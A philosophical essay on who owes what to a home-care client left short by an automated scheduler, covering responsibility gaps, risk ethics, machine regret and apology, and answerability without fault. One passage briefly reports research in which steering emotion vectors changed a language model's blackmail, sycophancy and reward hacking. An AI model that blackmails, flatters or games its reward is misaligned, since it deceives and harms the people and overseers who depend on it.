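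Moral remainder can therefore exist even when no one is to blame. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) took a similar view of airbags. When an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death "remains a wrong", but the manufacturer is not liable if it took every precaution that people could reasonably expect.

Assigning blame and liability can also fail to address a remainder. The agency could discipline its careless planner and pay a fine without telling Cora what had happened. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, describes how three companies responded to early crashes. Google admitted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016, and promised better software. Tesla denied all responsibility for a death in one of its cars that year, but expressed sympathy and promised to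 improve its sensors. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, Uber offered her family a settlement, which Nyholm calls an attempt to evade legal accountability. If he is right, Uber offered the money partly to avoid answering for her death.

*When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* treats blame, compensation and apology as separate functions of responsibility. It defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that standard theories assign and the amount that seems right, and argues that people need not fill every gap. A gap needs filling only if, among other conditions, something can be done about the harm and there are reasons to call on a particular person to do it. That last condition is hard to meet in Cora's case, because several people made decisions that led to her short week.

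### Four decisions behind one short week

Suppose a local council funded 60 hours of home care. The developer set the scheduler's objective, the agency chose to use the scheduler, and a coordinator approved Monday's schedule. One way to compare these decisions is to ask what would have changed for Cora if each had gone differently.

Only the council's decision explains why anyone had to go short. Nyholm recounts how the novelist Dorothy Allison refused to answer a puzzle about a single lifeboat that can reach either five people or one. She thought the only proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The philosopher Allen Wood agreed, and said that in many such puzzles the only real moral issue is how people let the situation arise. The Ethics Commission held that automation moves accountability from the driver to the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law, as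 well as to manufacturers and operators.

But the council may have faced a tragic choice of its own, if it could only have provided the ten hours by cutting respite care for disabled children. The agency may also have accepted three clients when it knew it had enough hours for only two and a half. A shortage of lifeboats does not explain why the only boat went to one place rather than another.

The developer's objective, to keep as many clients as possible above their thresholds, explains the pattern of the loss. The developer therefore influences how many people go short in a bad week, but not how many bad weeks there are. The designers of Matthias's lung-cancer program had more control because they also influenced how often it would give a false alarm.

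The agency's decision to use the scheduler had little effect on the hours, since no human planner would have done better, but more on whether anyone could explain the tie-break. If the coordinator had the authority, she could have swapped Cora for Ada, or delayed the schedule while she asked the council for more money. If she had no such authority and only thirty seconds to review the schedule, her approval was little more than a formality.

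So when Cora asks why she went short, the council can best explain why anyone did, and the developer can best explain why one person bore the whole loss. Neither can tell her why she bore it instead of Ada. The tie-break decided that, and the coordinator let the result stand.

### Whose stand-in the scheduler is

It may also be unclear on whose behalf the scheduler was choosing. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. If an artificial agent cannot be morally responsible, it makes decisions as a proxy for humans. It may stand in for what Thoma calls a low-level agent, such as its individual user or the kind of person who used to make each decision. It may instead stand in for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator who can control many of these decisions at once. In home care, the low-level agent would be the agency's planner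 and the high-level agent would be the developer.

The difference matters because the two can reasonably want different choices. Thoma imagines a rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody, an average of 1.5. Software that maximises the expected number of lives saved will always choose the second accident, even if the chance of success falls to 34 per cent, which gives an average of 1.02. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the certain rescue, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

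Suppose a designer must settle 100 such emergencies with one rule. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. The cautious rule looks unreasonable from the designer's position.

A small change to the home-care case has the same effect. A relief carer offers the missing ten hours but turns up only three weeks in four, and when she doesn't come, all three clients fall below their thresholds. Planning without her leaves one client short for certain, while counting on her leaves an average of 0.75 clients short. A planner who knows the three clients might still prefer to keep two of them safe. But over 300 such weeks, planning without her produces 300 shortfalls and counting on her produces about 225, with less than a one in 1,000 chance of producing more than 300. Like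 Thoma's figures, these assume that each case is independent. If flu keeps many relief carers at home in the same week, the developer can be much less confident that counting on them will lead to fewer shortfalls.

If the developer builds in the gamble and the relief carer stays home, the planner can say she would never have taken that risk with these three people. If the agency sets the scheduler to be cautious, the developer can say the extra shortfalls were the agency's choice. Thoma argues that it seems unfair to hold either responsible for a choice that makes sense only from the other's position. This is a problem for the popular view that designers and users share responsibility.

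Her argument has more force against blame than against the remainder. An agency that dislikes the gamble can still owe Cora an account of it, because the agency made her subject to a system that takes such gambles. Thoma also treats whose perspective the software should take and who is responsible as separate questions. If a developer imitates planners' judgement as closely as possible but gives them no control, most of the responsibility could still lie with the developer. The planner may still feel responsible. Thoma points out that users are often closest to the harm and have to live with the memory of it, and she calls feeling responsible without having had control "a considerable burden".

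### Three hundred tragic choices a year

The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars* sums up the designer's position as "Algorithms become policy." A developer decides what will happen in every week like the one a planner faces with Ada, Ben and Cora.

Suppose the scheduler makes 10,000 schedules a year, and 3 per cent of them cannot meet every client's threshold. The developer can then expect 300 tragic choices a year. If the schedules are independent, the number will fall between about 265 and 335 in 19 years out of 20, and a year with none is practically impossible. The developer could work this out before the first client signs up, but could not know that one of the 300 would involve Cora.

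The Ethics Commission thought that choosing a policy differs from choosing in a single case. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully under German law, but is not necessarily culpable, because a court can consider the particular circumstances afterwards. The Commission doubted that programmers could turn such judgements into general rules written in advance. A programmer writing those rules cannot claim to have panicked, and does not know the circumstances in which they will be applied.

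Not knowing who the victims will be can make a policy easier to justify. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner, even to save more people on the ground. Christoph Lütge, a member of the Commission, says in the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that the people on the airliner can be identified, whereas a car's programmers write a general rule to reduce casualties without knowing whom it will harm. The Commission compared such rules to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people who cannot be identified beforehand but is in everyone's interest when they accept it. It said that a rule to minimise the number of victims could be justifiable if it reduced the risk to every road user equally.

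The home-care scheduler involves both kinds of choice. Its developer sets a rule for unknown clients, but Cora's name is on Monday's schedule and her shortfall is certain. Of the four decisions, only the coordinator's involves seeing her name. Nyholm notes that trolley problems, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, also assume known outcomes, while people who program self-driving cars deal in probabilities.

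Foreseeing 300 tragic choices is not enough to make them the developer's. A statistician at an insurance company could make the same prediction and owe Cora nothing, because the statistician has no control over the schedules. The developer has some control, but may have used it well. If human planners would have left 500 clients short in the same year and the scheduler leaves only 300, it seems odd to count 300 losses against the developer without crediting it for the 200 it prevented. That is a good reason not to blame the developer, but it is a weaker answer to Cora, because the clients who were spared cannot waive her claim.

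A developer that expects 300 tragic choices cannot excuse each one as a surprise. It has time to build in a way to explain the result and give the client priority later. An agency that knows the figure can raise the same question with its funder before the year begins.

Luck complicates the matter for the agencies, because two may use the scheduler in the same way and only one may have a week in which several carers fall ill. Thoma reports an argument by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that it is unfair to hold only the unlucky users of self-driving cars responsible for crashes, and that all users should share responsibility. For home care, this is a good argument for a common fund to pay for repair. It is a less persuasive argument for sharing acknowledgement, since Cora would learn less from a letter from 190 agencies than from one from her own.

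### Whether a justified policy wrongs anyone

The main argument against attributing a moral remainder to the developer is that a policy may be justifiable to everyone in advance, and so wrong no one even when it causes harm. This argument often draws on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if principles no one could reasonably reject would forbid it.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) tests the argument on Jeb, an Amish farmer who gains nothing from air travel. Ten million people in his position live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling debris, so about ten of them will probably be injured. Jeb is one of them and loses an arm.

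Ex ante contractualists judge the policy by each person's prospects before anyone is hurt. On their view, a one-in-a-million risk is a small burden compared with giving up air travel, so allowing flights does not wrong Jeb. Ex post contractualists give full weight to the injury that somebody will foreseeably suffer, even though nobody yet knows who. They hold that Jeb could reasonably reject the policy unless it included enough compensation.

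Endörfer argues that the ex ante view has trouble explaining what Jeb is owed after the accident. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for his injury. At his one in a million risk, a promise of $500,000 if injured has an expected value of 50 cents, so before the accident a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer it to 50 cents for certain. The ex ante view therefore gives no grounds for objecting to paying everyone 50 cents and giving Jeb nothing more when he loses his arm. Endörfer calls treating Jeb this way callous. The home-care equivalent would be to take a few pence off every client's bill and then tell Cora that the discount had settled the matter.

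A defender of the ex ante view can reply that people have a duty to help someone who is badly hurt when they can do so with little sacrifice. Endörfer answers that if this duty covers only emergency aid, Jeb ends up much worse off than he needs to be. If it requires help worth as much as full compensation, the ex post view could allow flights too, and the ex ante view would lose its advantage of being less restrictive. That would weaken the ex ante view, but Jeb would still get the help. Endörfer uses "compensation" in a broad sense that does not require anyone to have done wrong, and adds that people might also owe Jeb an apology. So people may owe Jeb something even if the policy wronged nobody.

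The Ethics Commission allowed that programming autonomous vehicles to minimise casualties might be justified, but held that it is always wrong for these vehicles to kill or seriously injure people. On that view, a justified policy can still produce wrongs in individual cases. The Commission did not fully develop this position, and its members could not agree on what to do when several lives are already in immediate danger.

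The ex ante argument is also weaker in home care, because the risk is much larger than Jeb's. If the 10,000 schedules are weekly and each covers three clients, they serve about 580 people. If one client goes short in each of the 300 tragic choices and everyone is equally at risk, a client has roughly a 40 per cent chance of going short at least once a year. The risk may also be unequal. Under a rule that protects the client who would lose the largest share of their care, Ben never goes short, so Ada and Cora bear all the risk. The developer can tell them that this rule leaves each of them short in only half of such weeks, whereas a proportional cut would have left both short every time.

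That justifies the rule to Ada and Cora only if no more than 60 hours are available. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's argument that people can reasonably reject a risky practice when a similar benefit is available at lower risk. If the council could have paid for ten more hours without cutting something as important, Cora could object to the council's budget even before she knew she would be the one to go short.

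## Whether a system that is not a moral agent can regret

A human planner who leaves Cora ten hours short can regret it, even if nobody could have drawn up a better schedule. If the agency replaces the planner with scheduling software, either the software regrets the shortfall, somebody else does, or nobody does. Whether software can regret anything depends on what regret involves.

The planner's regret seems to have four parts. She sees the schedule as something she did. She understands what the missing hours mean for Cora, such as skipped meals and washing without help. She cares about this. Her concern moves her to put things right as far as she can, perhaps by ringing Cora or finding a spare carer.

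*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on systems that apologise, reports that writers on apology often describe regret as a wish to have decided differently. That fits a planner who misread Cora's file, but a planner who chose the best schedule available would choose it again and wish instead that she had not faced the choice. Harland and colleagues add that they searched the literature extensively and still could not say precisely what counts as regret in an apology.

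Software can imitate three of the ingredients of regret without feeling anything. A log can record that the scheduler cut the hours, a model trained on health records can predict that someone with Cora's needs is now more likely to fall, and a rule can give her priority next week. Caring is the hardest to reproduce. A developer can give Cora's losses a large weight in the scheduler's objective, but philosophers disagree about whether any weight amounts to caring. Some also doubt that a system can understand what a fall is if it has never been in pain.

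### Regret as a number

Machine learning has its own use of the word "regret", for the reward that a learner missed. Suppose a learner picks one action in each of T rounds. Its regret is the total reward that the best single action would have earned over all the rounds, minus the total reward that the learner obtained:

R(T) = maxₐ Σ rₜ(a) − Σ rₜ(aₜ)

Here rₜ(a) is the reward for action a in round t, aₜ is the action the learner chose, and both sums run over all T rounds. A learner that always picks the single best action overall has zero regret, and one that switches between actions can have negative regret.

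Suppose the agency has the same three clients and the same 60 hours each week for a year, and the scheduler's weekly reward is the number of clients who reach their thresholds. An equal split earns 1, because only Ben gets enough. The schedule of 25, 20 and 15 earns 2. If the scheduler tries the equal split for ten weeks and then switches to the better schedule, it earns 10 + 84 = 94 over 52 weeks. Using the better schedule from the start would have earned 104, so the regret is 10.

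Over the same year, clients go short twice a week for ten weeks and then once a week for 42, or 62 times in all. The regret of 10 counts only the shortfalls that a better choice would have avoided. The formula leaves out the other 52, which come from the tragic choices themselves, because the best action would have produced them too. A moral remainder persists in exactly the cases where the formula gives zero regret.

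*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) gives a more ambitious definition with the same feature. It models moral reasoning as a computation that an agent with limited time and computing power can only approximate. It defines moral regret as the value of the best available course of action minus the value of the one the agent chooses.

One worked example concerns a social network with two extremists, two moderates and a user who connects them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists or sanction the connector as well. Over two steps, sanctioning all three seems better, scoring −0.088 against −0.297. But resentment builds up later, and over an unlimited period sanctioning all three scores −0.955, compared with −0.634 for sanctioning only the extremists. A short-sighted moderator therefore incurs a regret of about 0.32. A far-sighted one incurs none, although −0.634 is still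 a bad result that reflects the polarisation left in the network.

Kanwal and colleagues come closer to tragic choices when they discuss rule-based ethics. They note that strict rules can rule out every option, and call this moral infeasibility. With only 60 hours available, the agency's three thresholds rule out every option. But in their framework, infeasibility is a limit on what rule-based strategies can handle, and there is no term for what follows once somebody has had to break a rule. The framework also cannot show the benefit of the most useful remedy. If the council paid for ten more hours, nobody would go short any more, but a perfect scheduler's regret would be zero both before and after the change.

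Research on language models has also tied regret to error. *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models* (2025) defines regret through the answers a model gives as its information changes, and studies only overt expressions of it. That definition would fit a model that withdraws its schedule after learning that Cora's brother has moved out. If the figures were right, no new information would reveal a mistake, and the model would have nothing to withdraw.

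### A guilt variable for a military robot

An early attempt to build something like guilt into a machine came from military robotics. Arkin, in *Moral Emotions for Robots*, traces it to work that he and Patrick Ulam published in 2009. Their "ethical adaptor" was software for an armed robot, and they tested it only in simulation. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, explain how it worked:

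1. Before the robot fires, the software estimates how many noncombatants and friendly soldiers the attack will harm and how much civilian property it will damage.
2. After the robot fires, the software estimates the actual harm from the robot's sensors and from reports by people nearby.
3. If the actual harm exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, a number called the guilt variable goes up. Criticism from a human operator can also raise it.
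4. As the variable passes a series of thresholds, the software switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum it switches off all of them, though the robot can still do jobs such as reconnaissance.
5. The variable cannot fall during the mission. The weapons stay off until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides the restriction and accepts responsibility for doing so.

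The amount of guilt added is a × (β − θ), where β is a weighted sum of the harm, θ is a threshold set for each robot, and a is a scaling factor that shrinks as the mission becomes more important. In one simulation, a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit after forecasting no civilian harm. The bomb kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building. Each death adds 1 point, the mistaken forecast of deaths adds 50, and the mistaken forecast of damage adds 25. The example leaves out θ, so the total of 77 is multiplied by 0.75, the scaling factor for a mission of medium importance, to give 57.75. The robot loses its bombs and has to use missiles against the next target. When more noncombatants die in that attack, the guilt variable reaches its maximum of 100 and the robot loses its remaining weapons.

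Arkin and colleagues chose these weights arbitrarily for the demonstration, so the exact figures matter less than what they measure. The two deaths account for 2 of the 77 points, and the errors in the forecast account for the other 75. On a mission of high importance, with a factor of 0.5, the same attack would add only 38.5 points. If the robot had forecast both deaths and the damage correctly, and the target had been important enough to justify them, the comparison in step 3 would have found no excess and the variable would not have changed. The designers intended this, because they wanted guilt to result only from unintended effects. Cora's shortfall would not have changed the variable either, since the scheduler forecasts it to the hour.

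The psychological model behind the adaptor treats an urge to make restitution as part of guilt, but the adaptor has no equivalent. It does not record who died, and it sends nothing to their families. Arkin and colleagues state that the robot does not experience guilt. They also acknowledge that it lacks compassion, which was hard to include because they found few models of it, but they argue that the laws of war already contain a good deal of it. The adaptor does provide some prevention. A robot that has just misjudged an attack loses the weapon that could do the most harm, and people have to find out what went wrong before the robot gets it back. The designers planned for these reviews to produce new prohibitions but had not built that part. Arkin later hoped to add compassion and remorse to robots that care for children and older people.

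### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Language models express regret far more fluently than that robot could. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) notes that models may say they are sorry when they make a mistake. It summarises a paper of the same name by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), who studied what happens inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of Anthropic's leading models, when it writes in this way.

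The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as "guilty" or "calm".

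The "guilty" vector raises the probability of words such as "conscience", "shame" and "blamed". It was also active when a user described going to a party and forgetting their mother's birthday, although the message never mentioned guilt. Other tests showed that the vectors track a message's meaning as well as its wording. In a message from a user who reported feeling great after taking a painkiller, raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active.

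To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and turned its choices into ratings like those of chess players. Then they strengthened one vector at a time while the model read about some of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised their ratings by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Other experiments found effects on blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions, and stress that they do not imply any subjective experience.

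Regret usually lasts, and the evidence that a model has lasting emotions is weaker. The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion matters to the current passage, whether it belongs to the user, a character or the assistant. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect a speaker's lasting emotional state, including one the speaker was hiding. On dialogues like those in its training data, it identified hidden emotions 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing among the 15 options. On ordinary documents, though, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that if the model has a lasting state of this kind, it may take a more complex form, or the model may reconstruct it from earlier text when needed.

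*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions the label "functional emotions" by comparing the findings with what emotions do in living things. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) offers a more specific test: whether the system has an internal structure that tracks its own history and circumstances, and that the concepts in its training data cannot fully explain. This would be better evidence than the effect of changing a vector. A model that learns to predict human writing may pick up the relations between fear, anger and shame in that writing without having any emotions of its own. Changing a vector would then change the output simply because the model uses emotion concepts to predict text.

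That test is hard for current language models to pass. Suppose one copy of a model drew up Monday's schedule and another did not. On Friday, someone gives both copies the same log and tells each that the schedule was its own. If their weights and inputs are identical, the two are equally likely to write something remorseful. A forged log would have the same effect as a real one. The model's connection to its act therefore depends on records that somebody else keeps, and without access to the log it would have no connection to Cora's lost hours. This does not show that a model could never regard an act as its own, since people have false memories too.

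A developer's intentions also influence what a model writes after a mistake. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour that the company wants from Claude, and is used directly in training. An apology from Claude is therefore evidence of Anthropic's aims as well as of anything inside the model. In the document, Anthropic itself also commits to acknowledging openly the ways in which Claude's behaviour departs from those aims. The document does not claim that Claude has feelings. Fortune (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it wants neither to overstate the likelihood that Claude's interests matter morally nor to "dismiss it out of hand".

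### Whose dilemma it is

Even if a future model had a lasting internal state that tracked its own decisions, Sparrow (2021) would doubt that it could feel remorse. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, he draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who holds that a moral dilemma always belongs to a particular person.

In Sparrow's "life-support" case, Adam has to make medical decisions for his father, Zack, who is in a coma after a car accident. With intensive treatment, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a philosopher who spent his career arguing for the greatest good of the greatest number, but in his own life he often put his family first. Adam loves him and does not know what to do. He consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts,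 follows its recommendation and sleeps well that night.

Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a recommended garage diagnose a fault in his car. Brian and Charles act sensibly, and if the advice is wrong, they can tell themselves they made the right choice on the information they had. Adam's behaviour looks shallow because, unlike Brian's sum, his decision as Zack's son is one that nobody else can make for him. If he later feels remorse, it will be about what he decided, not what the app calculated.

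Sparrow then considers machines that act rather than advise. A machine's decision would be a dilemma for the machine only if it made sense to say that the machine felt remorse. People would have to be able to imagine guilt blighting its life or forgiveness transforming it, and to tell real remorse from a good imitation. Sparrow argues that people do this with one another through faces, bodies and a shared life, and that no amount of output from a machine could settle whether it matched the machine's inner state. So the dilemmas belong to the people who design or use the machine.

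The argument about imitation seems weaker than the one about Adam. Sparrow considers only a machine's output, while Sofroniew and colleagues looked inside the model. They found a representation of situations in which a character hides an emotion, for example by staying outwardly calm when anger would be natural. Researchers may in time be able to detect some false remorse by showing that a model's apology does not match its internal state. But they would still need to know what real remorse would look like in a machine, and they cannot learn that from a vector for the concept of guilt.

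The argument about Adam also applies to home care. An agency whose staff never look at the weekly shortfalls is in Adam's position about 300 times a year. It has good advice and nobody is troubled, but the agency still made the decision to leave Cora short of care. In 2021, Sparrow wrote that when a machine meets a dilemma its designers and users could not anticipate, one or both of them become responsible for what it does. This is hard to reconcile with *Killer Robots*, where he thought it unfair to blame the programmers or the officer. The two positions are consistent only if, in 2021, he meant a responsibility other than blame, such as a duty to answer for what happened.

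Gogoshin (2023) replied in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* with a different version of the case. Adam has a personal AI called Hal, which has observed him for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide, and time is running out. He considers tossing a coin, but that seems flippant. Because nobody knows his father better than Adam does, or Adam better than Hal does, he asks Hal what he should do in light of his own values and his father's. Gogoshin thinks that few people would criticise him for this.

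The new version shows that Sparrow's Adam goes wrong in how he uses the app, and that taking moral advice from a machine need not be shallow. But Gogoshin agrees that the responsibility stays with Adam and accepts that Hal may have no values of its own. So Hal can be an excellent adviser without facing the dilemma itself.

Another part of the reply bears more closely on regret. People mostly fail morally through selfishness, inattention or weakness of will, when they already know what they ought to do. Remorse punishes them and makes them behave better next time. Gogoshin suggests that a machine might notice what matters morally and respond to it without any capacity for remorse, though the paper does not describe a machine that does. This suggestion separates what remorse does from how it feels. If the agency wants next week's schedule to take account of Cora's loss, it may not need a scheduler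 that suffers over the loss.

### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that a machine without feelings cannot respond to moral reasons. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being physically identical to a human that behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, insult people and apologise without feeling empathy or guilt. Véliz argues that algorithms resemble such zombies in some of their work.

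Véliz's main argument is that beings that cannot feel cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave. A robot that carries someone's heavy shopping is likewise only following an instruction, because it has no idea what aching arms are like. She allows that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because they know what pain is. By this standard, a scheduler can predict that Cora will fall but cannot grasp what falling would be like for her, and it lacks two of the four ingredients of regret, understanding and care.

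A functionalist, who identifies mental states by what they do, will reply that a system is a moral agent if it behaves like one in every relevant way. Véliz answers that machines will probably never match human moral judgement, because they follow measurable stand-ins for moral reasons. A robot programmed never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate a child, and adding an exception for vaccines would not prepare it for other exceptions. She also warns that if people start to blame algorithms, the humans who design and deploy them will escape blame and grow reckless.

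The example of the crying child is strongest as an objection to systems that follow simple rules. Current language models can usually explain why a vaccination is worth the tears, and predicting that no machine will ever judge well enough looks riskier than it did in 2021. The warning about recklessness is a good reason not to treat a scheduler as the culprit, but it is about the effects of calling something a moral agent and doesn't settle whether it is one. People can also share responsibility with another agent. An employer who overworks a nurse is still to blame, even though the nurse is a moral agent too.

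*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) defends the functionalist side more fully, arguing that four capacities necessary for moral agency do not require consciousness: acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. If Semler is right, an unfeeling scheduler could in principle treat Cora's need as a reason. The central disagreement with Véliz is over whether understanding harm requires some experience of it. One might test a system's understanding by changing the facts. If it adjusts its choices correctly when Cora gets a stairlift, starts a new medicine or becomes afraid of bathing alone, a functionalist will say that it understands her situation. Véliz will say that it has only become better at predicting her situation, and more tests of the same kind will not change her mind.

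In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, Tigard (2021) applies his practice-based view of responsibility to the machines themselves. He thinks AI is not similar enough to humans to bear the same kinds of responsibility, but accepts that moral communities now include artificial agents. People might then come to expect apologies from machines. This leaves open whether such an apology gives Cora anything.

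### Whether an AI's apology acknowledges anything

Harland and colleagues drew up a list of twelve components of an apology from research on human apologies. Nine are usually put into words: the word "sorry" or similar, acceptance of responsibility, a description of the harm, an explanation, an admission of moral fault, regret, a promise to change, an offer of repair and a request for forgiveness. The apologiser expresses the other three mostly through conduct, by engaging in dialogue with the victim, showing concern for them and keeping promises. In their example, a waiter called Taylor spills coffee on a customer's book while looking at a phone. Taylor's apology can include all twelve components, and Taylor can follow through by replacing the book and putting the phone away.

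If the scheduler wrote to Cora, it could explain her shortfall, the risks that come with it and the tie-break behind it. Its letter might be better than a human's on these points, because it has the figures and no reason to be embarrassed by them. It could also promise her priority next week if the agency had given it the power to keep that promise. But neither the scheduler nor a human planner in the same position should admit fault, because nobody was at fault. The planner could reasonably write "I feel terrible about this", but on present evidence the same statement from the scheduler would be unfounded.

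Harland and colleagues add that an offender can validly admit responsibility only if it caused the harm and is accountable for it, which requires understanding and controlling what it did. The scheduler caused the harm, but whether it is accountable is the same question that divides Véliz and Semler. The abilities the review lists for an apologising system are more modest. The system must be able to detect the harm if nobody reports it, work out how its behaviour caused it, explain why and adapt. An engineer could build a system with all these abilities without settling whether it is a moral agent.

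Acknowledgement also involves someone who takes in the other person's loss. For Sussman's doctor, that could include putting up with the neglected patient's anger. Cora can be angry with the scheduler, and it can reply patiently at any hour, but nobody has to put up with her anger. If the conversation goes no further than the software, the agency may not know that she complained. Early studies found that apologies made robots more likeable but did less to improve people's view of their intelligence. An agency therefore has a reason to use apologies even if nobody there has thought about the loss. *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models* raises the related worry that someone could manipulate a model's neurons to force false expressions of regret.

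However, people have long sent apologies by letter or through a messenger, and the messenger does not need to be sorry. If the coordinator reads the scheduler's letter, checks it and sends it in the agency's name, the agency has told Cora that it knows what happened to her. If her reply reaches the coordinator, she can also protest to a person. If the same letter were sent automatically, without any human knowing about it, it would still describe her week accurately, but nobody would have acknowledged what happened to her.

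### What the scheduler could do for Cora

If the scheduler is not a moral agent, it cannot supply agent-regret, but it can help with the other parts of the remainder. It is best suited to prevention. Each Monday it can count the clients below their thresholds and report to the agency and the council that ten more hours would have kept everyone safe. A planner might stop noticing the shortfall after forty weeks, but the software can keep reporting it just as promptly. It can also carry out some of the repair by giving Cora priority in the next tie. It can help with acknowledgement by gathering the facts and writing the letter, provided that a person takes responsibility for it.

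Carrying out a duty is different from having one. If a software update deletes the rule that gives Cora priority, the agency, not the scheduler, has broken a promise to her and must find another way to make up her hours.

In another paper, Semler asks readers to imagine artificial agents that respond to moral reasons and act from morality, yet feel nothing. If the scheduler were such an agent, it could give its own reasons for cutting Cora's hours, and she could hold it to a promise to restore them. Its letter would be an acknowledgement even if no human had signed it. Whether it could also regret the cut would depend on whether regret has to be felt. If it does, the scheduler could still do everything else a regretful planner does.

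The agency would still owe Cora an explanation, just as it did when it employed a human planner. If the scheduler could also feel regret, the agency would be giving some 300 tragic choices a year to a being that could suffer over each of them, and it would have to ask what it owed the scheduler too.

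## Developers and deployers who are not at fault

If the scheduler cannot answer to Cora for her short week, the next candidates are the people who built and deployed it. In the basic case, none of them did anything wrong. Some philosophers argue that they should take responsibility anyway by accepting the duties a wrongdoer would have, such as apology and repair. Anyone who argues this has to explain why developers and deployers owe Cora more than a kind stranger would, and has to avoid placing all the responsibility on whoever happens to be nearest to her.

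### Parents, dogs and developers

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze 2022) starts from cases in which people answer for behaviour that was not their own. At a family dinner, a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. Most people expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a diner at the next table might, they would seem to misunderstand something about being a parent. An owner whose dog bites a passer-by is in a similar position. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility, and it extends to credit, since people may praise the owner of a dog that rescues a stranger.

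Goetze explains these cases through moral entanglement. A person is entangled with someone or something when it is unclear where their own agency ends and the other's begins. The child decided to pour the gravy, but the parents' decisions over the years helped form the child, and nobody can say exactly how much. Goetze describes the lorry driver as entangled with his own past self, because he may wonder what he could have done differently. An entangled person has reasons to respond much as they would if the harm had been their own doing.

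Those reasons are stronger the more the connection matters to the person's identity. Being a parent is usually more central to someone's life than being a citizen. Parents may therefore be obliged to respond when their child hurts somebody, while a citizen may have only a reason to apologise for what her country did, and other considerations can outweigh that reason.

Developers are entangled with their systems in two ways. First, their decisions are built into what the system does, even when it learns from data, because somebody chose the data, wrote the function that scores its performance and judged when training had succeeded. Second, their profession connects them to the system, because computing professionals are usually best placed to anticipate harm and correct the system afterwards. Goetze thinks that if an autonomous drone kills a child, its developers, the military personnel who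 deployed it and the politicians who authorised it owe the family a response even if none of them is to blame. They might apologise, offer compensation and explain what happened. The developers might also fix the drone or give up military contracts.

The appeal to unclear boundaries is the least convincing part of this account. Suppose a perfect psychologist could show that nothing in how the parents raised their child had contributed to the gravy incident. The boundary would be clear, but most people would still expect the parents to help clean up. Their duty seems to come from being the child's parents. If so, the developers' professional role gives them a firmer reason to respond than uncertainty about where their agency ends.

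### Answering without fault

Kiener reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to identity or vagueness. He argues that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this strict moral answerability because it applies even to someone who took every reasonable precaution. The lorry driver is answerable because everyone who drives has to guard against collisions.

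Answering for a harm means explaining why one acted as one did and assuring the victims that one respects their rights. A driver who harms a child through no fault of his own can say that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control. An eyewitness who reports the accident isn't answering for it in this sense. The child's parents have a claim to hear from the driver himself, even if they already know from the police report that he was careful. Showing that he took care frees him from blame, whereas strict liability in law can make someone pay however careful they were.

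Kiener builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason "does not evaporate" when someone fails to act on it, and instead becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who does not take the children to the beach today has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver cannot undo the death, so Kiener argues that his next best thing includes answering to the family, and that calling it bad luck and walking away would disrespect them. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of the case and does not claim to have proved it. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees, because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the death does not reflect the driver's.

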